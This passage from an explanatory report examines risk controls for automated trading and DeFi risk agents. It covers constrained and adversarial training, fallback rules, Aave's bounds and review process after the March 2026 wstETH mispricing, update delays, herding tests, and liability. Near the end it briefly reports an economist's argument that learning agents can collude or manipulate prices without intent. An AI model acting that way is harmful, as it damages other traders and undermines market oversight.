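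Of the three policies compared earlier, A earns 0.85% on average but loses 40% in the worst 5% of runs, B earns 0.23% and loses 5%, and C never invests. If the worst-case loss must not exceed 10%, B is the best choice. To make the agent choose B with a fixed penalty instead, a designer would have to guess a value between 0.018 and 0.045 for each percentage point of loss. The agent would choose A if the penalty were smaller and C if it were larger.

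Adjusting λ automatically avoids having to guess its value, but can be unstable. Once the agent switches to B, it is well within the limit, so λ falls and the agent may switch back to A.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes portfolio management as a natural use of such limits. But the worst 5% of training runs may be much milder than the next crash, so a policy that meets the limit in training can break it once deployed.

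### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training searches for harsh conditions rather than relying on the data to contain them. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, the market maker trains against an adversary that gains whatever the market maker loses. The adversary chooses the conditions of each simulated trading session, including the price trend, the flow of orders and how far trades move the price.

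The trained market makers were compared in 19 simulated markets on their average results in the worst 10% of sessions. An earlier version of the method, whose adversary controlled fewer conditions, beat training on randomly chosen conditions in only 9 of the 19 markets. A new version, with both a stronger adversary and a network with memory that could recognise how a burst of orders was developing, did so in 18.

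The experiment doesn't show how much the adversary contributed, because the researchers didn't give the randomly trained market maker the same memory. The new version also did much better in the calm standard market, where protection against harsh conditions should matter least. A market maker trained only on that standard market came last in it, which suggests that some of the rivals were poorly trained. All 19 test markets were within the range of conditions that the adversary could choose, so they don't show how the new version would handle conditions outside its training range.

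Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, trained a market-making policy on the assumption that outcomes would be somewhat worse than its model of the market predicted. They fitted their simulator to real high-frequency data and compared this cautious policy with an ordinary one.

| Simulated condition | Average profit, ordinary → cautious | Average largest drawdown | Gap between quotes and market price |
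|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1,885 → 1,845 | 6.3 → 4.6 | 8–11% wider |
| Price stress | 1,899 → 1,847 | 5.2 → 4.4 | 8% wider |
| Liquidity dries up | 989 → 984 | 22.3 → 4.0 | Almost unchanged |
| More sellers than buyers | 2,587 → 2,575 | 107.8 → 34.0 | 2–6% narrower |
| Orders harder to fill | 429 → 384 | 13.9 → 7.7 | 10% wider |

When liquidity dried up, even the ordinary policy's drawdown was only about 2% of its average profit, so the large fall in drawdown started from a small base. These conditions were far from a crash. In a sixth scenario, with more buyers than sellers, the cautious policy's drawdown rose slightly, from 1.0 to 1.2.

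The cautious policy quoted wider spreads under price stress, so other traders paid more to trade. It didn't widen spreads when liquidity dried up, which shows that protecting a market maker doesn't always make trading more expensive. Chen and colleagues also found that too much caution can reduce profit in illiquid markets, because the market maker misses trades.

Evidence from real prices is more limited. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) trained neural networks to offset the risk of options on five US stocks, using price simulators fitted to successive periods. Networks trained with a joint form of adversarial training had lower risk in the test period than those trained with either of two simpler forms, in all ten combinations of stock and training method. The test period, 2024–2025, had milder drawdowns than the periods used for training and selection.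 The result suggests that the method isn't too cautious for calmer markets, but it provides little evidence of how the method would perform in a worse crash.

### A simpler policy to fall back on

None of these methods prepares an agent for every market. An owner can add a switch that hands control to a simple fixed rule when conditions look unfamiliar, for example when volatility exceeds 99% of the values in the training data. In markets like those in training, the fixed rule would be in control about 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

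The right fallback depends on what the agent does. A trader without debt can hold its position, but a borrower that does nothing may be liquidated. A liquidity provider can withdraw, which protects its owner but leaves the pool with less liquidity. The studies above tested learned policies without a fallback, so they don't measure how well one would work.

### Bounds on what a protocol's agent can change

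A protocol can restrict an agent regardless of how the agent makes decisions. In November 2025, holders of Aave's token approved a framework for doing this, with no votes against. According to Aave DAO's *Chaos Risk Agents* (2025), contracts on the blockchain check that each update is within a set range and that enough time has passed since the last one. Each agent receives only the permissions it needs, and a security company had audited the code. The update that undervalued wstETH in March 2026 passed these checks.

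*Manual Risk Agents*, an Aave proposal for updates that people initiate, lists typical bounds. Each update could change a liquidation threshold by at most half a percentage point, and slope2, the steep part of the interest-rate curve, by at most 20 points. Updates to either would have to be at least three days apart. Lowering an 80% threshold by half a point reduces health factors by about 0.6%, so only loans with a health factor below roughly 1.006 become unsafe. The bounds slow changes but don't cap their total, so ten such updates in a month would lower the threshold by five points.

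A bound on a setting also doesn't limit the setting's effect. In March, raising one setting by 3% lowered the value of borrowers' collateral by 2.85%, because the date paired with it moved too far. In its follow-up to the *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs therefore planned for its software to reject any update that put the cap below the current exchange rate plus a margin for expected growth, a check that would have stopped the March update.

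Chaos Labs also planned to keep the two settings consistent. With the snapshot limited to 1.1919, the software would set an earlier date to produce the intended cap. At the 9.68% yearly growth limit, that date would have been about four months back instead of seven days. People would step in if reaching the target within the bounds took too many updates.

One commenter suggested pausing liquidations whenever the price used by Aave dropped unexpectedly. Chaos Labs objected that the cap on the exchange rate must sometimes be below the reported rate, because it is meant to reject rates that someone has inflated. An automatic pause could therefore disable this protection during an attack.

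### Independent checks before an update

In its reply to the *Post-Mortem*, LlamaRisk recommended testing every automated update on a copy of the blockchain. Such a test catches pricing errors like the one in March but is less informative about interest rates. It can show what borrowers would owe at a rate of 22%, but not how many would repay or sell their collateral.

LlamaRisk also proposed that, before any agent receives authority, reviewers work out what would happen if it made the most extreme update its limits allow. This worst-case review suits learning agents especially well because reviewers don't have to understand the neural network. They would need to test combinations of settings, since the March update would have looked safe if they had examined each limit separately.

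LlamaRisk also wanted private access to the agents' test suites and a role in approving updates. These recommendations would have enlarged its role, but the incident supports them because at the time LlamaRisk could see only what reached the blockchain.

After Chaos Labs left Aave, LlamaRisk and Aave Labs took over the wallet that applies manual risk updates, and both must sign each update. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) explains that Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, a technical contractor, had previously shared the wallet on the same terms. The larger change was that automated updates, which had not needed a second signature, stopped.

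Requiring two signatures also lets either party block an urgent change. When a forum member asked what would happen if the two disagreed, LlamaRisk described each party's role but did not say how a dispute would be settled. Aave had also depended on automated systems that it lost when Chaos Labs left. LlamaRisk described these systems as critical infrastructure in its later proposal for a renewed contract.

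### What a delay costs

Under *Manual Risk Agents*, each update would be public for one day before taking effect, and LlamaRisk or a separate group of guardians could cancel it during that time. A day would have been ample time to catch the March error. But the correction, which restored the price after about four hours, was also an update. If it had faced the same wait, Aave would have undervalued wstETH for at least a day.

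A day is also far too long in a crash. The main cascade on 10 October 2025 took 40 minutes, and in February 2026 Aave's ETH pool almost ran out of available funds within hours.

The proposal's one emergency exception would let guardians immediately cut the limit on a token's total deposits or loans to almost nothing, which would stop new activity without affecting existing positions. It makes sense for changes that can't cause a liquidation to take effect at once, while changes to prices or liquidation thresholds should normally wait. Interest rates can still respond immediately if they follow a curve agreed in advance.

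Delaying routine updates may bring only a modest benefit. Chaos Labs reported thousands of safe updates. If one update in 3,000 caused a loss like the $1.03 million in March, the average loss would be about $340 per update, so a delay that prevented such errors would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. But one incident is a poor guide to the size of the next, and an error in a larger market could cost far more.

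### Testing a market for herding

Aldridge proposes a test for herding across a whole market that uses only the direction of price moves. It classifies the market as herding if more than half of the moves go in the same direction as the one before. Checks on a single agent or protocol can't detect market-wide herding. Neither can volatility or the frequency of large losses, which were the same in the herding and opposing pools described earlier.

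The test's reliability depends on the size of the feedback, β, compared with the standard deviation of the news, s. If news is normally distributed, Aldridge proves that the chance of a wrong answer is at most δ when the number of periods is at least

9 × (s/β)² × ln(1/δ)

No test that uses the full record of returns can achieve that error rate with fewer than

½ × (s/β)² × ln(1/(4δ))

For an error rate of 5%, the two bounds give:

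| Feedback relative to news (β/s) | Average run of falling hours | Hours that no test can do without | Hours that are always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 80 | 2,700 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 13 | 431 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3 | 108 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 1 | 27 |

When feedback is a tenth of the noise, detecting it takes at least about 80 hours of hourly data, and 112 days are always enough. By a standard approximation, the test needs roughly 425 hours, or 18 days. Feedback this weak lengthens the average fall only from 2.0 to 2.2 hours, while stronger herding matters more and is easier to detect.

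These guarantees assume that feedback exists and that only its direction is unknown. In a market with no feedback, the test would report herding about half the time. A regulator would need a test that can also return "no clear feedback", which requires more data.

Changing volatility is less of a problem, because the test ignores the size of price moves. But the test takes 18 days to give an answer, which is too slow for a regulator responding to a 40-minute cascade. Minute-by-minute prices would supply more data, although feedback might be different at that scale. The test is better suited to finding markets where herding is building up than to stopping a crash in progress.

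### Fees and payments to market makers

If a test did find herding, a pool could raise its trading fee. In Aldridge's main example, a fee above 0.216% per round trip drives out all the riders, which shortens the average run of falling hours from 3.59 to 2.62.

No fee on all trades can shorten it further, because trading against the herd loses money even without a fee. In a real pool, the fee could also do harm, because arbitrageurs would pay it too and would therefore leave larger price gaps uncorrected. The model does not include this effect.

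Paying market makers to take the other side works better in the model. In the earlier example, a rebate that increases their earnings from 0.20% to 0.21% raises the level of rider capital at which they leave from 0.51 to 0.77, and the level at which they return from 0.21 to 0.47. If they earn more than about 0.217%, they never leave, however many riders there are. Combining the rebate with a fee that removes the riders would shorten the average run to 2.00 hours.

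The payment needed depends on the pool's depth. If liquidity providers withdraw half the reserves, the same herd orders push the price by 0.6% an hour instead of 0.3%, and market makers need about 0.47% to stay, regardless of the number of riders. A rebate set in calm conditions could therefore fail in a crash. Aldridge also leaves out the risk market makers bear while holding a falling token, and doesn't explain who would fund the rebate. These results come from a model, and no one has yet tested them in a pool.

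### Who answers for an agent

The Bank of England warned in 2025 and 2026, as described earlier, about dangers from autonomous trading in ordinary markets, but its warnings don't determine who must act when an agent causes harm in DeFi. In a proposal that is not regulatory policy, the economist Goldstein argues that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of intent or communication, because learning agents can collude or manipulate prices without either.

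Several parties, all of them known, shared responsibility for the wstETH incident. Aave's token holders authorised the framework, Chaos Labs ran the agent, and Chainlink's service submitted the update. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator, but the plan in the *Post-Mortem* was for the token holders' treasury to pay any compensation that the recovered funds didn't cover.

That arrangement settled who would pay, but not who would have been legally liable if the token holders had refused. Traders harmed by an anonymous agent in a pool without an operator would have no named company to question and no treasury to claim compensation from.
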